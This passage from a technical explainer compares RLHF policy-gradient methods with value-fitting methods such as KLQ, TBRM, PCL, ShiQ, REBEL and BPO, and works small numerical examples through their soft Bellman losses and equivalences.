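| PPO | Yes, $V$ | No | No |
| RLOO | No | Yes, whole responses | No |
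| GRPO | No | Yes, whole responses | No |

Developers can mix these parts. Lambert notes that RLOO's advantage estimate works with PPO's clipping and that GRPO's works without it, so an algorithm's name doesn't always identify the update a training run used.

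## How does direct value fitting work?

In direct value fitting, a network supplies action values, a formula turns them into token probabilities, and training only ever corrects the values.

### The soft Bellman equation

Suppose we already know $Q(s,a)$ for every possible next token $a$ in state $s$. This is the reward still to come if the policy chooses $a$ and writes optimally afterwards, minus the KL penalties on the tokens after $a$. The best distribution over next tokens then maximises

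$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

The closed form derived for whole responses therefore applies:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}, \qquad V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

$V(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and it is also the best score attainable from $s$ onwards. If $s'$ is the text with $a$ appended, the action value is again any immediate reward plus the value of $s'$:

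$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s') = r(s,a) + \beta\log\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'\mid s')\,e^{Q(s',a')/\beta}$$

This is the soft Bellman equation for text, with $V = 0$ once the response has ended. It replaces the classical Bellman equation's maximum over next actions with a log-average, which approaches that maximum as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, prove that exactly one function satisfies the equation on all text the reference model can produce, and that the function's policy is the unique optimum of the penalised objective.

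In the station example with $\beta = 1$, we can solve the equation backwards. After "Turn", the reference model gives "around" 0.6 and "left" 0.4, and their rewards are 1 and 2, so

$$V(\text{Turn}) = \log(0.6\,e^1 + 0.4\,e^2) \approx 1.523$$

The reference model's average from that point is only 1.4. At the prompt, "Dunno" and "Turn" each have a reference probability of 0.5, so $V = \log(0.5\,e^0 + 0.5\,e^{1.523}) \approx 1.027$, which is the $V^*$ found earlier by summing over whole responses. The policy formula gives "Turn" a probability of $0.5\,e^{1.523-1.027} \approx 0.821$ and "left" after it a probability of $0.4\,e^{2-1.523} \approx 0.644$. Their product is 0.529, the optimal probability of "Turn left".

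The equation has a separate unknown for every token in every context, so nobody can solve for all of them in a language model. Practical methods instead train a network until the equation roughly holds on the tokens in sampled responses. The difference between the equation's two sides is called the Bellman residual.

### Why ordinary Q-learning doesn't carry over

Q-learning is the standard way to fit action values. It moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the one-step target $r(s,a) + V(s')$, where $V(s')$ comes from the network's current estimates. Using a model's own estimates as training targets is called bootstrapping.

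Q-learning can be slow in RLHF because the reward usually comes only at the last token. Suppose all action values in the station example start at zero. The first round of Q-learning moves "left" to 2 and "around" to 1, but leaves "Turn" at 0 because the value after "Turn" was still zero when the round began. The second round then moves "Turn" to 1.523. Clavier and colleagues point out that the reward travels back one token per update if each value has its own table entry, and that neural networks behave similarly. At that rate, the reward for a 2,000-token response would need 2,000 updates to reach the first token.

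The other problem is that Q-learning usually starts with a randomly initialised network and derives the policy directly from its values. In a board game, such a policy makes some bad early moves, but in language it produces strings of random tokens, which almost never receive a useful reward. Brown and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on natural language would be completely infeasible without a pretrained starting policy.

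Keeping $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the policy formula solves only part of this. The formula gives back the reference model if $Q$ is zero everywhere, but a randomly initialised network's outputs aren't all zero, and the formula divides its errors by $\beta$ before exponentiating them. With $\beta = 0.05$, an error of 0.2 in the gap between two tokens' $Q$ values changes their relative odds by a factor of about 55. Generating each token would also require running two large networks, the reference model and the $Q$ network.

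### KLQ: a policy inside the action value

Brown and colleagues' KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ) deals with the starting point by rearranging the policy formula:

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + V_\theta(s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is an ordinary language model, and $V_\theta$ comes from a value head, a small output layer added to the same network. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so all the log-ratios are zero and $Q_\theta(s,a) = V_\theta(s)$ for every token. The value head starts with random weights, but these don't affect the generated text because the head's output is the same for all tokens in a state and cannot change their relative probabilities.

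This form doesn't restrict which action values the network can represent, since any $Q$ corresponds to one policy and one state value. If we substitute $Q_\theta$ into the log-average that defines $V$, the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms cancel and the probabilities $\pi_\theta$ sum to 1, leaving $V_\theta$. The policy therefore always matches the current action values.

For the slow spread of the reward, KLQ uses λ-returns, which add up later temporal-difference errors with the same shrinking weights as GAE. The error at each token is

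$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\theta(s_{t+1}) - Q_\theta(s_t,a_t)$$

In general, this error would need the policy's average $Q$ at the next state, minus the KL penalty there. In KLQ's parametrisation the log-ratios inside $Q$ cancel that penalty exactly and leave $V_\theta(s_{t+1})$, so there is no sum over the vocabulary. The training target and loss are then

$$G_t = Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) + \sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad L_{\text{KLQ}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\big(Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) - G_t\big)^2\Big]$$

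KLQ computes each $G_t$ once per batch and holds it constant while it trains $Q_\theta$ for several passes over the data. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the later values cancel, as they do in GAE, leaving

$$G_t = r(y) - \beta\sum_{k>t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid s_k)}$$

This is the final reward minus the penalty on the tokens that followed. It reaches every token in the first round, but it is noisier than it would be with a lower $\lambda$.

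Suppose the station example uses $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 1$ and a network that can fit the average target exactly. In the first round the policy equals the reference model, so there is no penalty and every target is the final reward. "Around" gets an action value of 1 and "left" gets 2. These values are already correct, and they move the policy after "Turn" to its optimum of 0.356 for "around" and 0.644 for "left". "Turn" itself gets $0.6\times1 + 0.4\times2 = 1.4$, which is too low because the responses came from the reference model.

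In the second round, the policy has changed, so the later penalties now affect the target for "Turn". If "left" follows, the target is $2 - \log(0.644/0.4) \approx 1.523$, and if "around" follows, it is $1 - \log(0.356/0.6) \approx 1.523$. Both continuations give the same, correct value. Each round therefore measures the values of the policy that generated the responses, and fitting those values improves the policy.

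Brown and colleagues prove a bound on how quickly this kind of fitting converges to the $Q$ values of a fixed policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, one exact round of one-step targets reduces the largest error in $Q$ to at most 99% of its previous size. With the same $\gamma$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, one round reduces it to at most 83%. The bound guarantees no reduction at $\gamma = 1$, the setting for RLHF, but exact fitting still finishes after at most one round per token because responses have finite length.

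How much the policy learns depends on $\beta$. An error in $Q_\theta$ produces a gradient on the value head, and the gradient on the token's log-probability is $\beta$ times that. A fit could remove the error for a single sampled token by changing $V_\theta$ alone. But when tokens in the same state have different targets, one state value can't match them all, so the policy has to account for the differences. Few long contexts occur twice in the data, so KLQ relies on the network to generalise across similar contexts.

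KLQ generates responses from the current policy, as PPO does, and its exact updates match those of a modified PPO. KLQ optimised the penalised reward about as well as PPO in Brown and colleagues' small experiments with learned reward models.

### TBRM: one residual for the whole response

A language model already produces a logit $\ell_\theta(s,a)$ for every possible next token, and its log-probabilities follow from the logits:

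$$\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \ell_\theta(s,a) - v_\theta(s), \qquad v_\theta(s) = \log\sum_a e^{\ell_\theta(s,a)}$$

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (TBRM), use the logits as action values. To make the units match, divide the soft Bellman equation by $\beta$ and add $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$ to both sides. If $\ell = Q/\beta + \log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, then $v = V/\beta$, and the equation becomes

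$$\ell(s_t,a_t) = \frac{r_t}{\beta} + \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t) + v(s_{t+1})$$

The policy is the plain softmax of the logits, so generating text requires only the trained model. The model needs no value head because $v_\theta$ is a sum over logits it already computes.

The residual at token $t$ is the left side minus the right side. Substituting $\ell_\theta = \log\pi_\theta + v_\theta$ gives

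$$e_t = v_\theta(s_t) - v_\theta(s_{t+1}) + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} - \frac{r_t}{\beta}$$

A loss that squared each $e_t$ separately would spread the reward slowly, as one-step Q-learning does. TBRM adds the residuals up first and then squares the total. In the sum, each $-v_\theta(s_{t+1})$ cancels the $+v_\theta(s_{t+1})$ of the next token. Only the value at the prompt survives, since the value after the end is zero:

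$$L_{\text{TBRM}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\left(v_\theta(x) - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)^2$$

$D$ is the set of sampled responses. The loss needs only one reward per response, and that reward immediately affects the log-probability of every token.

One equation per response is enough to determine every token's probability if it holds for every response. In that case, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}\,e^{-v_\theta(x)}$. The probabilities must sum to 1, so $e^{v_\theta(x)}$ equals $Z$ and $\pi_\theta$ is the optimal policy. The response probabilities then determine the token probabilities. With a limited sample of responses, many policies fit the observed equations equally well, so the result depends on how the network generalises. Yuan and colleagues prove that the learned policy is close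 to optimal when the data cover enough of the relevant text.

Treat each response in the station example as a single action. The residual is then the response's logit minus $\log\pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, with starting logits equal to the reference model's log-probabilities, the numbers are:

| Response | Logit at start | Residual at start | Fitted logit, $\log\pi_{\text{ref}} + r$ | Exponential of fitted logit |
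|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunno | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| Turn around | −1.204 | −1 | −0.204 | 0.815 |
| Turn left | −1.609 | −2 | 0.391 | 1.478 |

The exponentials of the fitted logits sum to 2.793, so their log-sum-exp is 1.027, which is $V^*$. This method doesn't require a separate estimate of $Z$. The logit for "Dunno" is unchanged, but its probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.179 because the other logits rose.

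The gradient of the loss for one response is

$$2\,e(y)\,\big(\nabla v_\theta(x) + \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big),$$

where $e(y)$ is the quantity inside the square. If the reward is higher than the current logits account for, $e(y)$ is negative, and a gradient step raises both the response's probability and the prompt's value. A higher prompt value then makes the residuals of poor responses more positive, and later steps lower their probabilities. The prompt's value therefore acts as a learned baseline.

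In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, training starts from the reference model. Each step takes 128 mathematics problems, samples one or four answers to each from the current policy, and makes one update with this loss. The method uses no critic, importance ratio or clipping. On problems with checkable answers, it did about as well as PPO and GRPO or somewhat better.

They set $\beta$ to 0.002, so if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, $r/\beta$ is 500 for a correct answer. For a problem that the reference model solves a quarter of the time, an exact solution would need $v_\theta(x) \approx 498.6$ and would give wrong answers almost no probability. Training ran for only 760 steps, so it probably did not get close to this solution. The exact solution shows which way the loss pushes the model, but it poorly describes the model at the end of a run.

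TBRM's equation is the identity $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = r - V^*$ divided by $\beta$, and several other methods start from the same identity. Yuan and colleagues compare how each method handles $V^*$. Some methods estimate it from the exponentiated rewards of several responses to the same prompt, and others train a separate value network. Pairwise methods cancel $V^*$ by subtracting the equations for two responses to the same prompt. TBRM gets its value for $V^*$ from the logits for the first token of the response, so it needs only one response per prompt.

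### Why known transitions matter

Squaring a sampled residual would be a mistake in many other reinforcement learning problems. Suppose an action leads at random to one of several next states. The Bellman equation then involves the average next value, $Q(s,a) = r + \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, but each sample contains only one next state. For a random quantity $X$,

$$\mathbb{E}[X^2] = (\mathbb{E}[X])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(X)$$

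If $X$ is the sampled residual, we want to minimise its squared mean, $(\mathbb{E}[X])^2$, but squaring each sample also adds its variance, $\mathrm{Var}(X)$, to the expected loss. The variance depends on the values being trained, so training can also lower the loss by giving different next states similar values.

For example, suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state whose final reward is 0 or to one whose final reward is 2. The correct values are 1 for the action and 0 and 2 for the states. Minimising the squared residuals over all three values gives 1 for the action but 0.5 and 1.5 for the states. More data of the same kind won't fix this. Double sampling does, by drawing two independent next states for the same action and multiplying their residuals, since the average of that product has no variance term. However, most environments don't let a learner go back and draw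 a second next state.

This problem doesn't arise when a language model writes a response, because the text so far and the next token fully determine the next state. The variance is therefore zero, and one sample gives the exact Bellman error. Yuan and colleagues rely on this property throughout. Noise in the reward doesn't cause the problem either, because it adds the same amount to the loss whatever the weights are.

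The problem can return when something other than the policy adds to the text halfway through, such as a user's reply or web search results. The policy's last token then no longer determines the next state.

### Repeated targets or one fixed loss

Frozen targets are another way around double sampling. Q-learning usually treats $V(s')$ as a constant during each round of fitting. Its variance then doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so it no longer distorts the answer. The update is

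$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - r(s,a) - V_{\theta_k}(s')\big)^2\Big]$$

Each round is ordinary regression, but the next round has new targets and therefore a different loss. A low loss in one round shows that the network matched its previous estimates, which may be wrong. KLQ works this way, freezing its targets for each batch and then recomputing them. The deep Q-network approach does too, but it keeps an older copy of the network to supply the targets. Clavier and colleagues reject the extra copy for language models because RLHF already needs the trained model and the reference model in memory, and a third network would take up much more.

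Bellman residual minimisation uses the same weights to produce both sides of the equation and passes the gradient through both, without freezing either. For a given set of responses there is one loss, and the optimal values make it zero. Its weakness is that when a token's value is lower than the value of the text that follows it, training can shrink the residual by lowering the later value instead of raising the earlier one, even if the later value was right. TBRM mostly avoids this because the values between the prompt and the final reward cancel.

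Yuan and colleagues give an example in which frozen values cause a method to get stuck. Two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and $\beta = 0.1$. The network can represent only the uniform policy and the optimal one. If $v$ is frozen at 0, its value for the uniform policy, the residuals in the TBRM loss are −10 and 0 for the uniform policy and −9.31 for both actions under the optimal policy. The sums of squares are 100 and about 173, so the method keeps the uniform policy in this round and every later one. If $v$ isn't frozen, the loss for the optimal policy uses that policy's own value, 9.31, so both residuals are zero and the method selects it.

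The example is limited in scope because it freezes the value of the current state, as some path-based methods do. Standard soft Q-learning freezes only the value of the next state. The example has no next state, so soft Q-learning would find the optimal policy in a single round. A real network could also represent many policies between the example's two.

### From path consistency to ShiQ

The calculation for KLQ gave 1.523 after "Turn" whichever word came next. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on this property eight years before TBRM. With the KL penalty and no discounting, the optimal policy and values satisfy

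$$V(s_i) - V(s_j) = \sum_{t=i}^{j-1}\left[r_t - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right]$$

between any two points $i < j$ on any path. The proof adds up the one-step equations so that the values in between cancel, as in TBRM's derivation. Nachum and colleagues also prove a converse: if a policy and a value function satisfy the one-step equation for every state and action, both are optimal.

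Their method, path consistency learning (PCL), minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation over path segments of a fixed length. The equation holds on a path whichever policy produced it, so PCL can reuse old data without importance ratios. PCL trained on both fresh and stored episodes, and mostly sampled the stored ones in proportion to their exponentiated reward.

Ordinary Q-learning with a hard maximum can't safely use long stretches in this way, because once a path includes a suboptimal action, the rewards after it no longer match the value of acting optimally. In the soft version, the log-ratio for each action corrects for this mismatch. The penalty therefore also allows learning from several steps at a time on another policy's data.

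PCL used separate networks for the policy and the values. A variant, Unified PCL, derives both from a single $Q$ network, and when the stretches are one step long, it becomes a form of soft Q-learning. Soft Q-learning appeared in the same year as a method for continuous control. PCL and soft Q-learning both used an entropy bonus, which favours varied actions in general and does not involve a reference model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes the follow-up Trust-PCL, which used KL divergence (relative entropy). In 2022, Guo and colleagues applied path consistency to the logits of a text generator, with an extra network for the targets.

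ShiQ ("shifted Q") is Clavier and colleagues' version for language models. It makes three changes to the one-step soft Bellman loss. The first is to absorb $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$ into the logits, as TBRM does, so that a plain softmax gives the policy.

The second change corrects the starting point. Adding a constant to every logit in one state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so pretraining has no reason to prefer one constant to another. But the Bellman equation links the logits in one state to the log-sum-exp of the next. Suppose the reference model's log-sum-exp is 3 at the prompt and 5 after "Turn", and all rewards are zero. The reference model is already optimal, yet the one-step residual for "Turn" is −2, and training would change the weights for no benefit. ShiQ therefore subtracts the reference model's own numbers and fits

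$$\beta\big(\ell_\theta(s_t,a_t) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(s_t,a_t)\big) = r_t + \beta\big(v_\theta(s_{t+1}) - v_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1})\big)$$

Both differences are zero at the start, so a zero reward produces no gradient. TBRM has no such correction, but only the constant at the prompt affects it, and at $\beta = 0.002$ that constant is probably small compared with $r/\beta$.

Third, ShiQ replaces the one-step equation with path consistency from every position $t$ to the end of the response. With a single reward for the whole response, the loss is

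$$L_{\text{ShiQ}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\left(r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\ge t}\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\ge t}\mid s_t)} - \beta\big(v_\theta(s_t) - v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

where $y_{\ge t}$ is the part of the response from token $t$ onwards. The term for $t = 1$ is TBRM's squared residual multiplied by $\beta^2$, apart from the correction by $v_{\text{ref}}$.

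| Method | State value | Equations fitted | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCL | Separate network | Stretches of fixed length | Not frozen |
| KLQ | Added value head | One per token, with λ-returns | Frozen for each batch |
| TBRM | Log-sum-exp of the logits | One per response | Not frozen |
| ShiQ | Log-sum-exp, minus the reference model's | One per token, to the end of the response | Not frozen |

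ShiQ therefore gets one equation per token, while TBRM gets one per response. The extra equations determine the values in the middle of a response, which TBRM leaves free. For example, adding 10 to every logit at the fifth token changes ShiQ's loss but not TBRM's. If rewards arrive partway through a response, ShiQ counts each one only for the tokens up to and including the one that earned it, whereas TBRM uses only their total. Clavier and colleagues trained ShiQ entirely on stored responses, while Yuan and colleagues trained TBRM on new responses sampled from the current policy at every step, so their experiments don't show which loss is better.

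## When do the two make the same update?

One step of PPO can change the model's probabilities in the same way as one step of KLQ, even though PPO updates its policy explicitly and KLQ only fits values. How closely the two families match depends on whether we compare the policy at the end of training, the gradient of one step, or a whole round of fitting.

The penalised objective has a single optimum, $\pi^*$, so every method that fully optimises it reaches the same policy. *A short variational proof of equivalence* (2017) gives a proof for soft Q-learning and policy gradients, but only in expectation and after training to optimality. Developers stop training language models long before that point, so the updates made before then matter more.

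### Actor-critic methods as value fitting

O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016), in *Combining Policy Gradient and Q-Learning*, began with the point where a penalised policy gradient comes to rest. They used an entropy bonus, which amounts to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference, and noted that many of their results need only minor changes for a general KL penalty. If every action in every state has its own adjustable number, the gradient vanishes only when

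$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = Q^\pi(s,a) - c(s),$$

where $c(s)$ is the same for every action. The log-probabilities of a policy at rest therefore contain its action values, up to one constant per state. With shared weights, this holds only roughly.

They also compared the training updates of two methods. The first was an actor-critic with a softmax policy and a learned $V$. The second fitted action values with a network that computes $Q$ as a state value plus a preference for each action, minus the average preference, and chose actions by a softmax over the preferences. The two make identical updates if they start from the same weights, use the same error term, and average the preferences under the current policy. The last condition changes the value-fitting method, which would normally keep the averaging distribution fixed. With a one-step error, the actor-critic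 then matches expected SARSA, a classical algorithm that fits the action values of the current policy rather than those of the best policy.

The $Q^\pi$ in this analysis counts future rewards but omits the penalties on later tokens, which RLHF needs to include. So when a response has several tokens, the resting point can differ from $\pi^*$.

### The gradient of a squared error

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, described the earlier comparison of updates as informal and approximate, and proved an exact one for gradients. The response view shows how it works. Write the action value as $Q_\theta(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + v_\theta$ and fit it to the reward with the loss $L = \tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[(Q_\theta(y)-r(y))^2]$. The gradient is

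$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\big(\beta\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) + \nabla v_\theta\big)\Big(v_\theta + \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - r(y)\Big)\right]$$

Now suppose the responses come from the current policy, so $\mu = \pi_\theta$. Since $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero, $v_\theta$ drops out of the part that multiplies it, and what remains there is the policy gradient of the penalised objective:

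$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\nabla J(\pi_\theta) + \big(v_\theta - J(\pi_\theta)\big)\nabla v_\theta$$

The second part is the gradient of a critic's squared error. Together they make up an ordinary actor-critic update.

In the station example at $\beta = 1$, suppose the policy is still at the reference model, each response has its own logit, and $v$ is a separate number. The expected push on the logit for "Turn left" is its probability times its advantage, $0.2\times1.3 = 0.26$, whether $v$ is 0 or 0.7. If the responses are sampled uniformly instead of from the policy, the expected push is 0.467 at $v=0$ and 0.373 at $v=0.7$, so an error in the value estimate changes the expected policy update.

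Schulman and colleagues prove the same decomposition for sequences of actions and for any network that represents $Q$. The result requires the multi-step targets to be frozen and to come from the current policy's continuations. The equality holds only in expectation, so two methods with the same average gradient can still differ in noise.

The policy gradient has to count the penalties on later tokens as part of the return. Many implementations differentiate only the penalty at the current step, which ignores how a token affects the penalties that follow it. GRPO's separate penalty term also ignores this effect. PPO and RLOO include it when they subtract the penalty from the reward. Schulman and colleagues found that on Atari games, including later penalties worked as well as leaving them out, or possibly better, without retuning.

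Value fitting weights the two parts differently from an ordinary actor-critic loss. Its policy part carries a factor of $\beta$, so the critic's error gets a relative weight of $1/\beta$. In the Atari experiments, $\beta$ was 0.01, which made this weight 100, while the actor-critic algorithm A2C normally used 0.5. Training was unstable at 100 for both soft Q-learning and A2C. When Schulman and colleagues rescaled the gradients to restore A2C's usual balance, soft Q-learning closely followed A2C's learning. Two methods whose gradients are equivalent up to this weighting can therefore behave very differently at default settings.

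The same calculation applies to TBRM, which squares one residual per response. Yuan and colleagues sampled new responses for each update, so TBRM meets the sampling condition, and the policy part of its expected gradient points along $\nabla J$. But its value is the log-sum-exp of the policy's own logits, so the value part changes the policy too. Treat each response as one action again, and drop a common factor of 2:

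| Response | Logit change, policy part | Logit change, value part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunno | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Turn around | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Turn left | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

The value part raises each logit in proportion to its probability, which favours responses that are already common. It becomes zero once $v_\theta$ matches the current policy's score, $J(\pi_\theta)/\beta$. At TBRM's $\beta$ of 0.002, that score can be in the hundreds, so the value part may last for much of a run.

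### A whole round of KLQ

A match between gradients covers only the first step on a batch. Brown and colleagues compare complete rounds, in which each method solves its own optimisation problem exactly before collecting new data. They allow a KLQ round to move only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the old action values to the new targets:

$$Q_{k+1} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_k + \alpha\,G$$

Here $G$ is the expected λ-return. KLQ's policy is always proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Q/\beta}$, so substituting $Q_{k+1}$ gives

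$$\pi_{k+1} \propto \pi_k^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\alpha}\;e^{\alpha G/\beta}$$

This is the exponentially weighted update with a reference penalty, at the step size that satisfies

$$\frac1\eta = \beta\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

For example, when $\alpha = 1/3$ and $\beta = 1$, $\eta$ is 0.5. One round changes the station policy from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.382, 0.320, 0.298), the same policy that the explicit step with that $\eta$ produced.

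The matching version of PPO replaces clipping with a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$, whereas the usual penalty version uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi)$. Its critic also differs from the standard one, because the targets subtract the new policy's log-ratio instead of the old policy's. Both methods need states from the current policy and a full solution for every token in every context, which a few gradient steps on a neural network don't provide.

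Brown and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ in all their experiments, so $1/\eta = 0$ in the formula and there is no penalty for leaving the previous policy. The proposition relates KLQ to PPO, but the algorithm they tested corresponds to a PPO variant in which only the reference penalty and the limited number of gradient steps constrain the policy.

Schulman and colleagues had found a similar link. Their regression also moves the targets only part of the way, and it gives a natural policy gradient step if the state values stay fixed during the fit. If the state values can change, they absorb some of the measured advantage and the policy moves less.

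### Fitting the exponential step by least squares

The matches so far start from value fitting and arrive at a policy update. Several recent methods instead start from the exponentially weighted update and turn it into a regression.

Take the sampler $\mu$ as the old policy. In the response view, the logarithm of the ideal step is

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\mu(y)} = \eta\,r(y) - \log Z$$

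REBEL, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is one of the pairwise methods that cancel $\log Z$ by subtracting the equations for two responses to the same prompt. It fits the difference in log-ratios to the difference in rewards:

$$L_{\text{REBEL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\left(\frac1\eta\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y')}{\mu(y')}\Big) - \big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\right)^2\right]$$

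"Turn left" and "Dunno" differ in reward by 2, so at $\eta = 0.5$ their log-ratios should differ by 1. The exact step does this by raising the log-probability of "Turn left" by 0.569 and lowering that of "Dunno" by 0.431.

Bellman Policy Optimization (BPO), from Song and colleagues, works with tokens and doesn't need pairs. For one token, the logarithm of the ideal step is

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)} = \eta A^\mu(s,a) - \log Z(s)$$

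Average both sides over tokens from the sampler. The advantages average to zero, and the left side becomes $-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}})$. Therefore

$$\log Z(s) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

and the condition for each token no longer contains a sum of exponentiated advantages:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)} + \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\big) = \eta A^\mu(s,a)$$

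It still contains an advantage at every token. But each token simply extends the text, so $A^\mu(s_t,a_t) = V^\mu(s_{t+1}) - V^\mu(s_t)$. Adding these up along a response cancels every value in the middle and leaves the final reward minus the value of the prompt. BPO's residual is the amount by which the summed condition fails for the policy in training:

$$\delta_\theta(y) = \eta\big(r(y) - V^\mu(x)\big) - \sum_t\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)} + \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

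We can check this on "Turn left" at $\eta = 0.5$. The token-level step raises the probability of "Turn" from 0.5 to 0.668 and of "left" from 0.4 to 0.524. The log-ratios are 0.290 and 0.269, and the KL terms at the two positions are 0.060 and 0.031. These four numbers add up to 0.65, which is 0.5 times the response's advantage of 1.3, so the residual is zero.

For any policy, the error at each token averages to zero under the sampler, whatever text came before. The cross terms in the squared sum therefore average out, and the expected square of the sum equals the sum of the expected squares. This means an error at one token can't hide an opposite error at another, as it otherwise could when a sum is squared. Song and colleagues prove that minimising $\delta_\theta^2$ over the sampler's responses has the token-level mirror descent step as its only solution, on all text the sampler can produce.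 The prompt value $V^\mu(x)$ is the sampler's average reward on that prompt, which can be estimated from a group of responses without a critic.

### What BPO trains with in practice

The practical loss departs from this regression in several ways:

- **A linearised residual.** The gradient of $\delta_\theta^2$ multiplies each token's term by the current residual. BPO replaces this factor with $r - V^\mu(x)$, its value when $\pi_\theta = \mu$. The push on a response no longer shrinks as the policy approaches its target.
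- **GRPO's advantages.** BPO replaces $r - V^\mu(x)$ with GRPO's advantage, including the division by the group's standard deviation.
- **A two-outcome KL.** The full KL term sums over the vocabulary. BPO distinguishes only the sampled token from all others, which turns the correction into the weight $\frac{1-\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}{1-\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}$.
- **Numerical limits.** The loss adds 0.1 to the top and bottom of this weight, caps it at 3, and masks some tokens by a rule like GRPO's clipping.

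After these changes, the loss is the same as GRPO's except that a different weight replaces the importance ratio. The two weights are large for different tokens. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the importance ratio is 10, but BPO's weight stays near 1. If a common token's probability rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the importance ratio is only 1.06, while BPO's weight is 2 before smoothing and 1.33 after.

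Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, shows that with the two-outcome KL, the errors no longer average to zero at each token, so the exact mirror descent target may not be a fixed point of the update. BPO scored higher than GRPO on mathematics problems with checkable answers, but that comparison tested the practical loss, not the exact regression, and the training used no penalty towards a reference model.

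### The importance ratio is the difference

Zhang's own framework, KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO), contains REBEL and exact BPO as special cases and gives a precise relation between fitting the ideal step and following the policy gradient. Let $f$ be the signal, such as a reward or an advantage, and define the residual

$$e_\theta(y) = \frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)} - f(y) + c, \qquad c = \frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^{\eta f(y)}\big]$$

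It is zero everywhere when $\pi_\theta$ is the ideal new policy. The regression loss $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\mathbb{E}_\mu[e_\theta^2]$ has the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The explicit approach maximises $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[f] - \frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\mu)$ directly. The negative of its gradient, written as an average over the sampler's responses, is

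$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\,e_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

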